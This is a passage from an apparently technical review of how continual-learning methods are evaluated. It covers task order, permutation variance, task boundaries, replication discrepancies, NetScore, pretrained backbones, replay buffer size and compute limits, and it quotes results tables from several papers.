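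Whether agreement between consecutive labels is a flaw also depends on the application. If users label each photograph before the next one arrives, "the same place as last time" is a useful prediction, and a deployed system should use it. But this prediction requires no image recognition, so next-example accuracy should be reported with the score of the blind classifier, which never sees the photographs. OverAdapt's 27% on CLOC is 25 points above random guessing but only 10 points above the blind classifier.

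## How much depends on the permutation drawn and on where the stream is cut?

An order such as class-iid is a rule for building streams, and a permutation is one stream that the rule allows. Each run uses one permutation. The 40 classes of OpenLORIS can follow one another in about $8 \times 10^{47}$ sequences. Cups come right after mugs in some of them and thirty classes later in others. No class returns in any of these streams, but a learner may still do better on some than on others.

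In 2022 Hayes and Kanan averaged over three permutations on OpenLORIS and Places-LT and used a single one on Places-365. The precision of an average depends on the number of runs and the spread between them, not on the number of possible sequences, even when there are $10^{47}$. Suppose accuracy varies between permutations with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, roughly the spread that Hajizada and colleagues found with one video per class. With three permutations for each of two learners, the averages must differ by about 5.7 points to be significant at the 5% level in an ordinary t-test. In low-shot order, NCM's 48.2% is therefore clearly better than fine-tuning's 12.3%, but replay's 48.8% is not clearly better than NCM's. Running both learners on the same permutations and comparing them pair by pair can reveal smaller differences, because a hard sequence often lowers both learners' accuracy.

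Three draws are also unlikely to include any of the worst tenth of all sequences. The chance is 27%, and raising it to 95% takes 29 draws.

The lack of repeated runs on Places-365 hardly matters for order-invariant learners. SLDA's lead over NCM (39.3% to 33.9%) would be practically the same with any sequence of classes. Replay scores 32.3% on the class-ordered stream, only 1.6 points below NCM, and another sequence might reverse their ranking.

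A new draw can change the data as well as the order. In the experiment by Hajizada and colleagues, NCM's accuracy varied about as much between runs as the other learners' did. NCM ends with the same averages for a given set of videos in any order, so its variation must have come from which videos were drawn.

### All 24 orders of four tasks

Four tasks have only 24 possible orders, few enough to try them all. *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did this for motion forecasting, in which a network predicts where a road user will be a short time later. The tasks were four kinds of road layout. Plain fine-tuning and three methods that store old examples each learned the tasks in every order three times, for 288 runs in total.

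The main measure was the distance in metres between the true endpoint and the closest of the network's predictions. Averaged over the four methods, the error on each task just after the network learned it ranged from 0.97 m in the best order to 6.92 m in the worst. Averaged over all orders, the best and worst methods differed by only 0.62 m. Order explained 71% of the variation in this error, and the choice of method explained 1%.

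The choice of first task accounted for nearly all of the order effect. The urban merge task has 5,378 training records, while the others have between 50,905 and 134,269. A network that started with urban merge learned that task very badly. The table gives average errors in metres by starting task. Because the scores are errors, negative backward transfer means later training improved performance on earlier tasks.

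| Starting task | Error on that task right after training | Average error on each task right after training | Backward transfer | Final error on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban merge | 21.52 | 6.25 | −12.23 | 1.28 |
| Highway merge | 2.77 | 1.81 | −0.12 | 1.52 |
| Intersection | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.52 | 1.50 |
| Roundabout | 1.32 | 1.45 | 0.54 | 1.48 |

Runs that start with the urban merge look very bad in the second and third columns and very good in the fourth because the network began with a very large error on one task and later recovered from it. These runs ended with the lowest error of the four groups.

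The formula for backward transfer exaggerates this recovery. Li and colleagues average the change in error over every later stage, so the first task is counted at all three later stages and gets a weight of $\frac{1}{3}(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3}) = \frac{11}{18}$. In the 2017 formula, which measures the change only at the end of training, each of the three earlier tasks would have a weight of $\frac{1}{3}$.

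The ranking of the four methods by error right after learning also reversed completely between two orders that differed only in their last two tasks. Both orders began with the urban merge, so the first stage was identical, and most of the reversal came from random differences between training runs in that stage. An experimenter with one run per order could easily have mistaken the reversal for an effect of the order.

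Li and colleagues therefore counted the orders in which the leading method beat the runner-up by more than one standard deviation between repeated runs. When they measured distance, this happened in 4 of the 24 orders for errors right after learning, 10 for backward transfer and 17 for final error. When they measured the share of clear misses, the counts were 2, 11 and 16. In the orders counted for final error, the leader was always SyReM, a replay method that also restricts updates harmful to stored examples. One standard deviation is a lenient threshold, since with three runs per method a t-test at the 5% level would require a gap of about 2.3 standard deviations. Even so, final error clearly separated the methods better than the other two measures.

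They advise stating which orders each average includes and reporting results for each order and each starting task, as well as the final error and a version of the early error that leaves out the first task. Any weighting of orders should be fixed before the results are known. When there are too many orders to try, they recommend a sample in which each task comes first equally often.

The size of the starting task's effect may be specific to this dataset, where the smallest task was also the most unusual. A pretrained frozen backbone should reduce the effect, because its features are already good before the first class arrives. The advice about starting tasks matters more for experiments that train a network on the first few classes and then freeze it.

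Faber, Smendowski and Corizzo (2026), in *Towards Principled Continual Anomaly Detection*, chose task orders instead of drawing them at random. Their benchmarks for detecting network attacks come with six orders of the same tasks: easy to hard and the reverse, least to most transferable and the reverse, one with small changes between consecutive tasks, and one with large changes. They ask users to report results for all six so that the results don't depend on a single favourable order.

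On one dataset, a detector trained on one task after another averaged 54.5 on a scale where 50 is guessing, with a standard deviation of 11.5 across the six orders. With replay it averaged 83.0 with a standard deviation of 3.3, so replay improved the score and made it less dependent on the order. But order does not cause all of such a spread. Faber and colleagues also trained a separate expert for each task, which earlier tasks cannot affect, and on another dataset one type of expert still had a standard deviation of 10.5. Either random differences between training runs or the way the score weights the tasks must account for this.

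### Should neighbouring tasks be similar?

*Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which Bell and Lawrence measured the distance between every pair of tasks and compared the sequences with the shortest and longest total distance. Simple neural networks often did better on the longest sequence, where neighbouring tasks were dissimilar, although the differences were not always statistically significant. Bell and Lawrence had expected it to work best to put similar tasks next to each other, an order in which each task might prepare the learner for the next. Li and Hiratani later also concluded, with stronger statistics, that dissimilar neighbours often work better. They recommended leaving the most typical tasks, those most like the others, until the end.

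Tsipory and colleagues tested this idea with "greedy" orders, in which the next task is always the remaining one that would change the model most or on which the model currently has the largest error. They randomly divided the classes of CIFAR-100 into 50 two-way classification tasks and trained a linear classifier on a pretrained network's features. Both rules gave higher average accuracy than random orders. Estimating the errors from 1% of the data, or five images per class, worked about as well as using all of it. A household robot couldn't use such a rule on its own stream, because it would need examples of every future task to choose the next one.

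The evidence on how to order new classes is less consistent. In some class-incremental experiments, results were better when consecutive tasks were similar, but Tsipory and colleagues point out that these experiments also changed which classes shared a task. A task with varied classes prepares the model better for the other tasks in any order, so the benefit may come from the grouping rather than the order.

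The best order also depends on how the learner is scored. Placing similar tasks next to each other helps when the learner has to predict each new example before seeing its label, because the last task resembles the next one. If the learner instead has to do well on everything at the end, it seems better to place dissimilar tasks next to each other, for reasons that can be shown with linear models.

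### How a slow sweep causes forgetting

Suppose a model has two adjustable weights and each task consists of one equation. The solutions of each task form a line in the plane, and all the lines pass through one point, $w_\star$, which solves every task. Training on a task until the model solves it perfectly moves the weights to the nearest point on that task's line.

Suppose the model starts at a distance of 1 from $w_\star$ and learns 90 tasks whose lines turn by one degree at a time. The first line is one degree away from the direction in which the model lies, and the last is at a right angle to it. Each step moves the model a short way onto the next line and multiplies its distance from $w_\star$ by $\cos 1^\circ = 0.99985$. After solving all 90 tasks in turn, the model is still at a distance of 0.986, because it has mostly moved around $w_\star$ instead of towards it.

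The loss on a task is half the squared distance from its line. Averaged over the 90 tasks, it was 0.253 before training and 0.241 afterwards. The loss on each task was zero just after the model learned it, so 0.241 is also the average forgetting. With 900 tasks and smaller turns, the average forgetting rises to 0.249. Theorists call this catastrophic forgetting, which in this setting means that the loss on old tasks does not shrink to zero however long the sequence becomes.

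In a random order of the same 90 lines, consecutive lines differ by about 30 degrees on average. A turn of 30 degrees removes a quarter of the squared distance to $w_\star$, so a few dozen tasks are enough to bring the model very close to it, even if no task is repeated.

### What the theorem on random orders proves

Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, proved that this works for any collection of linear regression tasks with a common solution. Suppose the model starts at zero and learns the tasks in a random order, each at most once. After $k$ tasks, its expected forgetting is no larger than the smaller of

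$$\frac{7\,\|w_\star\|^2R^2}{(k-1)^{1/4}}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{(d-\bar r+1)\,\|w_\star\|^2R^2}{k-1}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of weights, $\bar r$ is the average number of independent equations per task, $w_\star$ is the smallest common solution, and $R$ measures how large the inputs can be. In the example with 90 lines, $d = 2$ and the other three quantities equal 1, so the bound is $2/89$, or about 0.022, which is less than a tenth of the forgetting in the slow sweep.

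The main idea of the proof comes from Pythagoras's theorem. Because the model always moves to the nearest solution of the new task, its squared distance from $w_\star$ falls by exactly the square of the distance it moves. These squares add up to at most $\|w_\star\|^2$, the squared distance at the start. In a long sequence, most moves must therefore be small, and a small move means the model had nearly solved the new task before training on it.

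This is also true in the slow sweep, but only because each new task is almost a copy of the last one. In a random order, the next task is drawn at random from all those remaining, so a model that can usually solve it before training on it must be good at the whole collection, including the tasks it learned long ago. The hard part of the proof is getting from an average over all steps to the final model, which is why the general bound shrinks so slowly.

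The bound is too weak to constrain the results of most experiments. Forgetting can never exceed $\tfrac12\|w_\star\|^2R^2$ in this setting, because the model never moves further from $w_\star$. The term with the fourth root falls below that limit only after 38,416 tasks. The other term gives a tighter bound when the model has few weights, but large networks have many. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2025) tightened the general bound to $10\,\|w_\star\|^2R^2/\sqrt{T}$ for a single pass through $T$ tasks, which falls below the limit after about 400 tasks.

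If the experimenter draws each task at random from the whole collection, so that tasks can repeat, the theory is now nearly complete. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, 2026) traces how successive papers improved the guaranteed rate from $1/k^{1/4}$ to $1/\sqrt{k}$, then $1/k^{3/4}$ and finally $1/k$, and gives a simpler proof of the $1/k$ rate. No proof can guarantee a faster rate in general.

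Even the improved theorems leave out much of what happens in an online stream. They assume that one set of weights solves every task exactly and that the model trains on each task until it solves it. They cover loss on the training data, not generalisation to new objects. They also bound only the average over orders, so a particular draw can be worse. In the example, the average is at most 0.022, but up to 9% of the orders could still cause as much forgetting as the slow sweep.

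These limits explain why the theorem does not conflict with fine-tuning's 2.9% on Places-365, where the classes presumably also came in an arbitrary order. A linear classifier with at most 1,280 features per image cannot fit 1.8 million photographs exactly, and the learner took only one step per image. The general bounds would also need more than 365 classes.

Based on their result, Evron and colleagues warn that random task order, which many popular benchmarks use, may itself reduce forgetting in a long enough sequence, whatever the method. They cite experiments by Lesort and co-workers in which each task contained a random subset of the classes and forgetting faded even under ordinary training, although classes could reappear in later tasks. Real conditions often change gradually, as in the slow sweep, so a benchmark with random orders may be easier than the conditions it is meant to represent.

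### Greedy orders can fail

If large turns are good, always choosing the largest available turn should work better than choosing at random. It did work better on random regression problems with 50 tasks, and Tsipory and colleagues also proved a good bound for the special case in which each task leaves only one direction undetermined, as in the example with lines.

In general, however, a greedy order can fail where a random one cannot. Tsipory and colleagues constructed collections of $d-1$ tasks, for any $d$ of at least 30, on which both greedy rules end with an average loss of at least

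$$\frac18-\frac1{4d}$$

on a scale where 1 is the largest possible value. With 999 tasks in 1,000 dimensions this is nearly 0.125, and making the sequence longer doesn't bring it down. Their simulation of such a collection showed the loss on earlier tasks slowly rising throughout training.

The failure depends on visiting each task only once. If the greedy rule may choose a task again, the loss shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt[3]{k}$. Switching from greedy to random selection once the moves become small also prevents the failure. In the experiments, this mixture did better than a purely random order but worse than a purely greedy one. The constructed collections are worst cases, and nothing suggests that ordinary image classes resemble them, but they show that an order with good average results can still fail on some collections of tasks.

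### Where does one task end?

In a continuous stream, the experimenter has to decide where one task stops and the next begins, and forgetting scores depend on that decision even when it doesn't affect training. The invented learner that went through mugs, hats, bottles and gloves had an average forgetting of 0.40 when each class counted as a task. Suppose the experimenter instead treats mugs and hats as one task and bottles and gloves as another. Accuracy on the first pair was 0.70 when the learner finished it and 0.45 at the end, so forgetting is now 0.25. The learner's predictions and its final accuracy of 0.55 are the same in both cases.

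*Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* predicts that for any learner whose updates don't use the task boundaries, moving the boundaries leaves accuracy on each example unchanged but can alter forgetting and transfer scores. Final accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore a safer measure for such learners.

Many methods use the task boundaries. At the end of each task, elastic weight consolidation works out which weights are important, and some replay methods update their memory. For these methods, moving a boundary changes the learner as well as the score.

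Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, measured the combined effect on 40 weeks of traffic from a Czech internet provider. They trained a network to forecast a property of the traffic for 100 internet addresses, ten minutes ahead. They cut the same stream into windows of 9, 30 or 44 days, which gives roughly 31, 9 or 6 tasks, and used the same network and the same four training methods each time. Learning without Forgetting trains a network to keep reproducing its earlier outputs. The errors are mean squared errors multiplied by 1,000, and positive backward transfer means improvement. Each cell gives the results for 9, 30 and 44 days, in that order.

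| Method | Forgetting | Backward transfer | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.08 / 0.11 / 5.71 | 0.36 / 0.10 / −5.65 | 12.58 / 10.58 / 30.38 |
| Replay | 0.20 / −0.01 / 2.15 | 1.67 / 0.45 / −1.95 | 13.04 / 10.88 / 30.88 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | −0.03 / −0.01 / −0.27 | 0.60 / 0.11 / 0.75 | 13.43 / 10.77 / 26.95 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 0.07 / 0.10 / −0.54 | 0.89 / 0.21 / 0.62 | 12.57 / 10.52 / 27.04 |

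Fine-tuning forgets almost nothing with 9-day or 30-day tasks but more than fifty times as much with 44-day tasks, so an experimenter who used only the shorter tasks might conclude that this stream needs no protection against forgetting. Replay forgets more than fine-tuning with 9-day tasks and less than half as much as fine-tuning with 44-day tasks. Elastic weight consolidation goes from the highest average error of the four methods to the lowest.

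Filat and colleagues give no spread over repeated runs, so small differences, such as the 0.09 that puts elastic weight consolidation first at 44 days, may be chance. The jump in error from about 11 to about 30 is much less likely to be chance, because it appears for all four methods. But the errors are not in quite the same units, because the experimenters divided each task's target values by the largest value in its training data. A longer window usually contains a larger maximum, which would make its errors look smaller, so the scaling probably doesn't explain the jump. Each task also supplies its own test data, so changing where the stream is cut changes the test.

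Filat and colleagues propose a way to detect a fragile cut before training anything. They shift each boundary at random by up to a day and measure how much this changes the statistical differences between tasks. Sensitivity fell from 0.12 for 9-day tasks to 0.08 for 30-day tasks and 0.06 for 44-day tasks. This measure doesn't predict the results in the table. The errors differ most between the 30-day and 44-day cuts, even though the 44-day cut looks the most robust and those two cuts are the most alike by a related measure. The paper doesn't report any training on the shifted boundaries, so it's unknown whether low sensitivity means stable scores.

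*Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* tests the same thing in a more artificial setting. The weights of a small "teacher" network move gradually along a fixed path, and a larger "student" network learns to imitate the teacher. The experimenters divided the path into 5, 10 or 50 tasks and kept the total number of training examples at 10,000. With more tasks, the student ended with larger errors on the parts of the path least like the final task and smaller errors on the parts most like it, even when those similar parts came early. Reversing the order of the 50 tasks reversed the pattern of errors along the path, and shuffling them removed any link between a task's place on the path and how well the student remembered it.

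The finer cuts also changed the data. Each task used the teacher at a single point on its path, so a student with 5 tasks was trained on 5 versions of the teacher and a student with 50 tasks on 50. The experiment shows that it matters how finely one samples a changing stream, but it doesn't isolate the effect of moving the task boundaries in fixed data.

The same paper reviews 14 widely used benchmarks and finds that most leave such choices largely unspecified. Researchers divide CIFAR-100 into tasks of 2 to 50 classes. They usually redraw the grouping and the sequence for each run, so two papers' results on "Split CIFAR-100" may have no streams in common. The standard random split also does not determine whether the classes within a task are closely related, such as different trees, or unrelated. Of the 14, only LIBERO, a set of robot manipulation tasks, specifies which factors vary within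 each group of tasks and which stay fixed.

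## When is a comparison between two learners unsound?

In 2026, Shanbhag and colleagues reported two scores for their replay method on CIFAR-100, 61.6% and 14.3%. For the higher score, the model received the task number with every test image and chose among five classes. For the lower one, it chose among all the classes it had met, 100 by the end. The buffer size, number of tasks and training settings also differed. Shanbhag and colleagues compare methods only within one of these protocols. Readers comparing scores from different papers need at least as much care, because the differences in procedure are harder to see.

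### One protocol, two sets of results

In 2023 Loo and colleagues reused the protocol of Hayes and Kanan and added a classifier of their own, so the seven older classifiers should score about the same in both papers. On OpenLORIS they do, to within 0.2 points. On Places-365 some of them don't. These are final accuracies in per cent, averaged over the five backbones:

| Learner | Hayes and Kanan, iid | Loo and colleagues, iid | Hayes and Kanan, class-iid | Loo and colleagues, class-iid |
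|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning baseline | 44.0 | 25.1 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Replay, 20 per class | 44.1 | 31.5 | 32.3 | 27.1 |
| Perceptron | 32.2 | 32.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| SLDA | 39.3 | 38.7 | 39.3 | 38.7 |
| NCM | 33.9 | 33.1 | 33.9 | 30.7 |
| Naive Bayes | 12.7 | 12.4 | 12.7 | 12.4 |

On the shuffled stream, four of the six learners are within 0.8 points of their 2022 scores, while fine-tuning is 18.9 points lower and replay 12.6 points lower. The scores of SLDA, NCM and naive Bayes would have changed much more if the features, the training images or the test set had changed substantially. Fine-tuning and replay are the only two learners that take gradient steps, so they are the only two for which an experimenter has to choose a learning rate. Hayes and Kanan used 0.0001 on this dataset. Loo and colleagues give no learning rates and don't discuss the lower scores, so the cause is unknown.

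The lower scores change several conclusions. Fine-tuning beat NCM by 10.1 points on the shuffled stream in 2022 but trailed it by 8.0 in 2023. Replay's gap between the two orders shrank from 11.8 points to 4.4 because its accuracy fell on both streams and fell more on the shuffled one, so the smaller gap does not show better protection against forgetting.

A new method's lead also depends on its competitors' scores. Loo and colleagues' classifier scored 46.5% on the shuffled stream, 7.8 points above the best older classifier in their table but only 2.4 points above the replay score from 2022. On the class-ordered stream, SLDA is the strongest older classifier in both papers, and the lead is 7.7 or 7.1 points depending on which paper's SLDA score one uses. The claim that the new classifier is better is therefore much safer for the class-ordered stream than for the shuffled one.

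### What an order-invariant control can catch

NCM's two scores in the 2023 table, 33.1% and 30.7%, can't both be right. NCM's final averages are the same for any order of the same data, as an earlier section proved. The scores for each backbone make the problem clearer:

| NCM in Loo and colleagues | MobileNet (small) | MobileNet (large) | EfficientNet-B0 | EfficientNet-B1 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
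| Places-365, iid | 28.5 | 33.2 | 36.1 | 35.6 | 32.2 |
| Places-365, class-iid | 26.5 | 30.9 | 33.6 | 32.9 | 30.0 |
| Places-LT, both orders | 26.5 | 30.9 | 33.6 | 32.9 | 30.0 |

The class-ordered scores for Places-365 are identical to the scores for Places-LT, although Places-LT has far fewer training images. The printed averages for these rows are 30.7, 30.6 and 30.8. The five scores in each row average 30.8, and rounding cannot explain the 30.6.

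In the same experiment, SLDA and naive Bayes have the same Places-365 scores under both orders with every backbone. If the class-ordered stream had lacked some images, or the features had changed, those scores should have differed too, so the discrepancy seems to affect only the NCM row. Loo and colleagues describe NCM as relatively unaffected by order and do not explain the 2.4-point difference, which is not evidence that NCM forgets.

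Naive Bayes has a similar problem on Places-LT. With ResNet-18 it scores 10.0% on the shuffled stream and 0.1% on the class-ordered one, while its scores with the other four backbones are the same in both orders. In the 2022 study it scored 0.1% with ResNet-18 in both orders. The 10.0% score raises the shuffled average from 9.6% to 11.5%, so a reader who looked only at averages would see a small, plausible effect of order.

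An order-invariant control such as NCM can reveal errors in the images, the features and the bookkeeping, but not poor training of the gradient-based learners. NCM's shuffled score was nearly the same in both papers, yet fine-tuning's differed by 18.9 points. One way to check the training is to compare each learner's results with earlier results for the same learner on the same stream.

### A single score for accuracy, memory and time

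Small devices need learners that are cheap as well as accurate. Hayes and Kanan argue that if two learners have similar accuracy, the one that needs less memory and computation is preferable, and that a single number makes such trade-offs easier to see. They use NetScore, which Alexander Wong introduced in 2019 for comparing neural networks:

$$\Omega = s\,\log\frac{a^{\alpha}}{p^{\beta}\,c^{\gamma}}.$$

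Here $a$ is the final accuracy in per cent, $p$ is the total number of parameters stored by the backbone and classifier, and $c$ is the running time of the experiment in seconds. The study sets $s = 20$, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = \gamma = 0.25$. This Omega is unrelated to the Omega that compares a learner with an offline model.

NCM with the smaller MobileNet reached 44.2% in low-shot instance order, with 950,048 parameters and a running time of 1,035 seconds. With natural logarithms, its NetScore is

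$$20\,(2\ln 44.2 - 0.25\ln 950{,}048 - 0.25\ln 1{,}035) = 20\,(7.577 - 3.441 - 1.736) = 48.0,$$

which is the published value. The paper writes only "log" and mentions the decibel scale, which uses base 10. With base 10 the same learner scores 20.9. Loo and colleagues print accuracies as fractions, and putting 0.442 into the natural-log formula instead of 44.2 lowers the score by $40\ln 100 = 184$, to −136.

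Neither choice affects the ranking within a paper, as long as the paper applies it to every learner, but the exponents do. With $\beta = \gamma = 0.25$, doubling the accuracy makes up for 256 times as many parameters, but with $\beta = \gamma = 0.5$, only 16 times as many. Hayes and Kanan computed both versions. With EfficientNet-B1, replay with 20 images per class beats NCM 43.0 to 42.5 under the smaller exponents and loses −72.8 to −72.5 under the larger ones. They chose the smaller exponents to keep most scores above zero, which has little to do with how much memory or time matters on a phone.

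The replication shows how easily a paper can misreport such a choice. Loo and colleagues state exponents of 0.25, but their scores for the seven older learners match the 2022 scores for exponents of 0.5. Their own classifier's score of −75.3 with the smaller MobileNet also makes sense only with 0.5. With 0.25, the product of parameters and seconds would have to be about $10^{20}$, so a run of 1,000 seconds would imply a model with about $10^{17}$ parameters. A reader who trusted the stated exponents could wrongly conclude that NCM's score fell from 48.0 in 2022 to −55.5 in 2023.

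Even with identical formulas, running time depends on the computer. A machine twice as fast adds $5\ln 2 = 3.5$ points to every score, and NCM's average lead over replay with 20 images per class is only 0.6 points.

The total also hides much of the difference between the classifiers. With the smaller MobileNet, NCM stores 23,040 numbers of its own and replay stores 483,840, or 21 times as many. Replay loses 2.0 points for this. With the much larger ResNet-18, the ratio is still 21, but replay loses only 0.2 points because the backbone is far larger than either classifier. Reporting accuracy, classifier memory, backbone size and time in separate columns is more informative.

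### Averages over different datasets

Hayes and colleagues' replay paper reports an average for each storage rule and each order. For iid and class-iid order, the average covers iCubWorld 1.0, CORe50 and CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs. For instance and class-instance order, it excludes CUB-200, which has no videos. The table compares the published averages with averages over the two video datasets alone. All figures are Omega scores relative to an offline model.

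| Order | ExStream, published | ExStream, videos only | Queue, published | Queue, videos only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iid | 0.898 | 0.952 | 0.874 | 0.960 |
| class-iid | 0.870 | 0.911 | 0.776 | 0.813 |
| instance | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.861 | 0.861 |
| class-instance | 0.926 | 0.926 | 0.705 | 0.705 |

ExStream's published average is higher in class-instance order than on shuffled data, but on the datasets that both orders share, it does worse in class-instance order. The reversal occurs because the bird dataset, which is harder for ExStream (0.789 in iid order), counts only toward the averages for shuffled images. Dividing by an offline model's accuracy reduces the differences between datasets but doesn't remove them.

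The bird dataset, CUB-200, also determines which rule ranks first on shuffled data. ExStream beats the queue in the published average but trails it on the video datasets. The comparison is legitimate because both rules were tested on all three datasets, but the winner depends on which datasets the experimenters included. The overall average that Hayes and colleagues use to rank the methods combines ten results, including two from CUB-200, neither of which uses a video order.

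In the 2022 study, OpenLORIS and the Places datasets never appear in the same order. Fine-tuning scored 44.0% on shuffled Places-365 and 89.8% on instance-ordered OpenLORIS, a rise of 45.8 points. NCM rose by 46.9 points between the same two streams, and order can't have contributed to that rise. The change of dataset could therefore account for all of fine-tuning's rise. Subtracting one rise from the other wouldn't give the effect of order either, because the two learners may not benefit equally from an easier dataset.

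Places-365 and Places-LT share a test set and both orders, which led Hayes and Kanan to compare them directly. On the long-tailed version, accuracy fell by 3.1 points for NCM, 7.0 for replay with 20 images per class and 7.8 for SLDA, and they concluded that NCM handles imbalance better. But the long-tailed version is also far smaller, and NCM may need fewer images because it learns only one average per class. Training on a balanced sample of 62,500 images, about 171 per class, would have separated the two explanations. Loo and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the same two datasets.

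Averaging over backbones can also mislead, especially with logarithmic scores. Naive Bayes has a published average NetScore of 7.1, but this combines an average of 30.8 with four of the backbones and −87.4 with ResNet-18, where its accuracy is 2.1%.

### Pretrained features

A classifier on a frozen backbone can do well because the backbone is good. On class-ordered Places-365 with 20 images per class, NCM beats replay on four of the five backbones and trails by 0.1 points on the fifth. But replay scores 35.8% on EfficientNet-B0 and NCM only 32.8% on ResNet-18, so comparing just those two results would reverse the ranking. Such a mismatch of backbones is a real risk because ResNet-18 is a common choice in continual learning. Hayes and Kanan urge researchers to consider alternatives to it, since the EfficientNets gave better results with fewer parameters.

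A backbone's training data matter as much as its design. ImageNet's categories include coffee mugs and cowboy hats, so a backbone trained on it has an advantage on a stream of mugs and hats. The size of this advantage is hard to judge. Ayub and Wagner's classifiers lost about 12 points when a backbone trained on CIFAR-100 replaced one trained on ImageNet, but the switch changed the amount and variety of the pretraining data as well as its overlap with the stream.

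A learner can also benefit from pretraining through its buffer. Shanbhag and colleagues train their main network on the stream but use a separate frozen network, pretrained on ImageNet, to choose which images to store. Their method led the best competitor by 5.4 points on balanced Tiny ImageNet but was level with it on balanced CIFAR-100. The larger lead might be because Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, so the frozen network had already learned its classes from labels. However, when the model had to choose among all classes, the method's lead on Tiny ImageNet was only 0.4 points with 200 stored images, and it was slightly behind with 2,000.

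They also tried three frozen networks for choosing the images, including CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text instead of ImageNet labels. On CIFAR-100, the three scored within 0.7 points at every buffer size. What appears to be the same configuration scored 23.5% in this test and 25.2% in the main results, so differences of 0.7 points are too small to interpret. The choice of network therefore seems to matter little on CIFAR-100. Repeating the test on Tiny ImageNet would give more information about overlap.

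A random-feature baseline measures what pretraining contributes. The experimenter replaces the pretrained backbone with a frozen network of random weights, like the one Jučas and Pan use, and runs the same classifier on the same stream. If two classifiers perform very differently on pretrained features but equally well on random ones, the difference depends on having good features. Neither the 2022 study nor its replication includes this baseline.

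Hayes and Kanan defend frozen features as a way to save computing time on small devices, though they acknowledge that ImageNet features may not suit every application and suggest trying other pretraining data. Their defence justifies comparing classifiers on the same frozen backbone, but not comparing one of those classifiers with a network that had to learn its features from the stream.

### Memory

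A comparison involving replay needs to specify the buffer size, because its effect on accuracy depends on the data order. On Places-365, storing 20 images per class instead of 2 raises replay's accuracy by 0.7 points in iid order and by 11.6 points in class-iid order. In class-iid order, replay with 2 images per class scores 20.7%, about the same as streaming one-vs-rest, while replay with 20 comes close to NCM.

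Hayes and Kanan chose twenty per class because it is common in the literature, and two per class because it needs about as much memory as the other classifiers. SLDA needs more, because its covariance matrix has one row per feature and each row takes as much room as a stored feature vector. With an EfficientNet, the matrix takes as much room as 1,280 vectors, which is 32 per class on OpenLORIS but only 3.5 per class on Places-365.

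The larger buffer is therefore smaller than SLDA's matrix on OpenLORIS and 5.7 times as large on Places-365. With EfficientNet-B0, accounting for memory strengthens the published rankings, since the winner uses less memory in both cases (replay in low-shot order, SLDA in class-iid order). With ResNet-18, it weakens the low-shot ranking. Replay leads SLDA there by 44.7% to 44.2%, but it stores 800 vectors, while SLDA uses the memory of 512. With 80 vectors replay scores 37.3%, so it would probably fall behind SLDA at equal memory.

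On F-SIOL-310, Hayes and Kanan's replay learner stored at most 44 images, two per class. Loo and colleagues label theirs "20pc", for 20 per class, but their streams have only 5 or 10 images per class, so a buffer of that size would hold the entire stream. If the label is right, Loo and colleagues' 60.0% and Hayes and Kanan's 57.3% come from quite different learners.

Buffer size can also reverse rankings among replay methods. Shanbhag and colleagues report results on CIFAR-10 over 15 runs, with a single pass through class-incremental tasks. MIR replays the stored images whose error the next update would raise most, and GSS keeps images that produce varied gradients. Accuracies are in per cent:

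| Method | 200 stored images | 2,000 stored images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 32.6 | 49.3 |
| iCaRL | 38.7 | 39.6 |
| GSS | 33.8 | 41.7 |
| MIR | 21.5 | 46.4 |

iCaRL is 6.0 points ahead of plain replay with the small buffer and 9.8 points behind with the large one. MIR goes from last place to second. Plain replay varied a lot between runs, with a reported spread of 5.1 points at the small size and 7.5 at the large one. If these are standard deviations, averaging over 15 runs makes both gaps between iCaRL and plain replay much too large for chance.

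A comparison can also be unsound when one learner replays more stored images per update than the other. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning* compared plain replay, which drew 10 stored images for each update, with the nearest-class-mean replay method described earlier, which drew 118. With 8,000 stored images on CIFAR-100, plain replay's accuracy rose from 34.9% to 43.0% when it also drew 118, matching the other method. The advantage that had seemed to come from the other method's new loss function and classifier came from replaying more images. The study found no method that was best at every memory size.

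Dividing the buffer evenly among classes can have a similar effect. On the version of CIFAR-100 with uneven class sizes, Shanbhag and colleagues' method scored 54.9%, while the strongest competitor, BCSR, scored 47.3%. They also tested a buffer that gives each class equal space and fills it at random, which scored 52.9%. Most of the lead therefore came from the equal division, and only about 2 points came from the rule for selecting images. Without the random-fill test, readers would probably have attributed the lead to the selection rule.

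### Computation and the speed of the stream

Most benchmarks pause the stream until the learner has finished its update, but a real source such as a camera keeps producing data. *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) simulates a stream that doesn't pause, using CLOC's time-ordered photographs in groups of 128. Plain replay is just fast enough to train on every group. A method that needs three times the computation trains on only one group in three, and makes its predictions with an outdated network in the meantime.

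The table shows each method's compute relative to plain replay and its next-example accuracy in per cent. ACE is the method called ER-ACE in an earlier section. RWalk penalises changes to important weights, and PoLRS trains three copies of the network to adjust the learning rate.

| Method | Relative cost | 10,000 stored images | 40,000 stored images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 1 | 18.1 | 20.3 |
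| ACE | 1 | 17.5 | 19.4 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 1.3 | 16.9 | 18.7 |
| RWalk | 2 | 14.6 | 16.1 |
| MIR | 2.5 | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| PoLRS | 3 | 12.4 | 13.6 |
| GSS | 6 | 8.0 | 9.1 |

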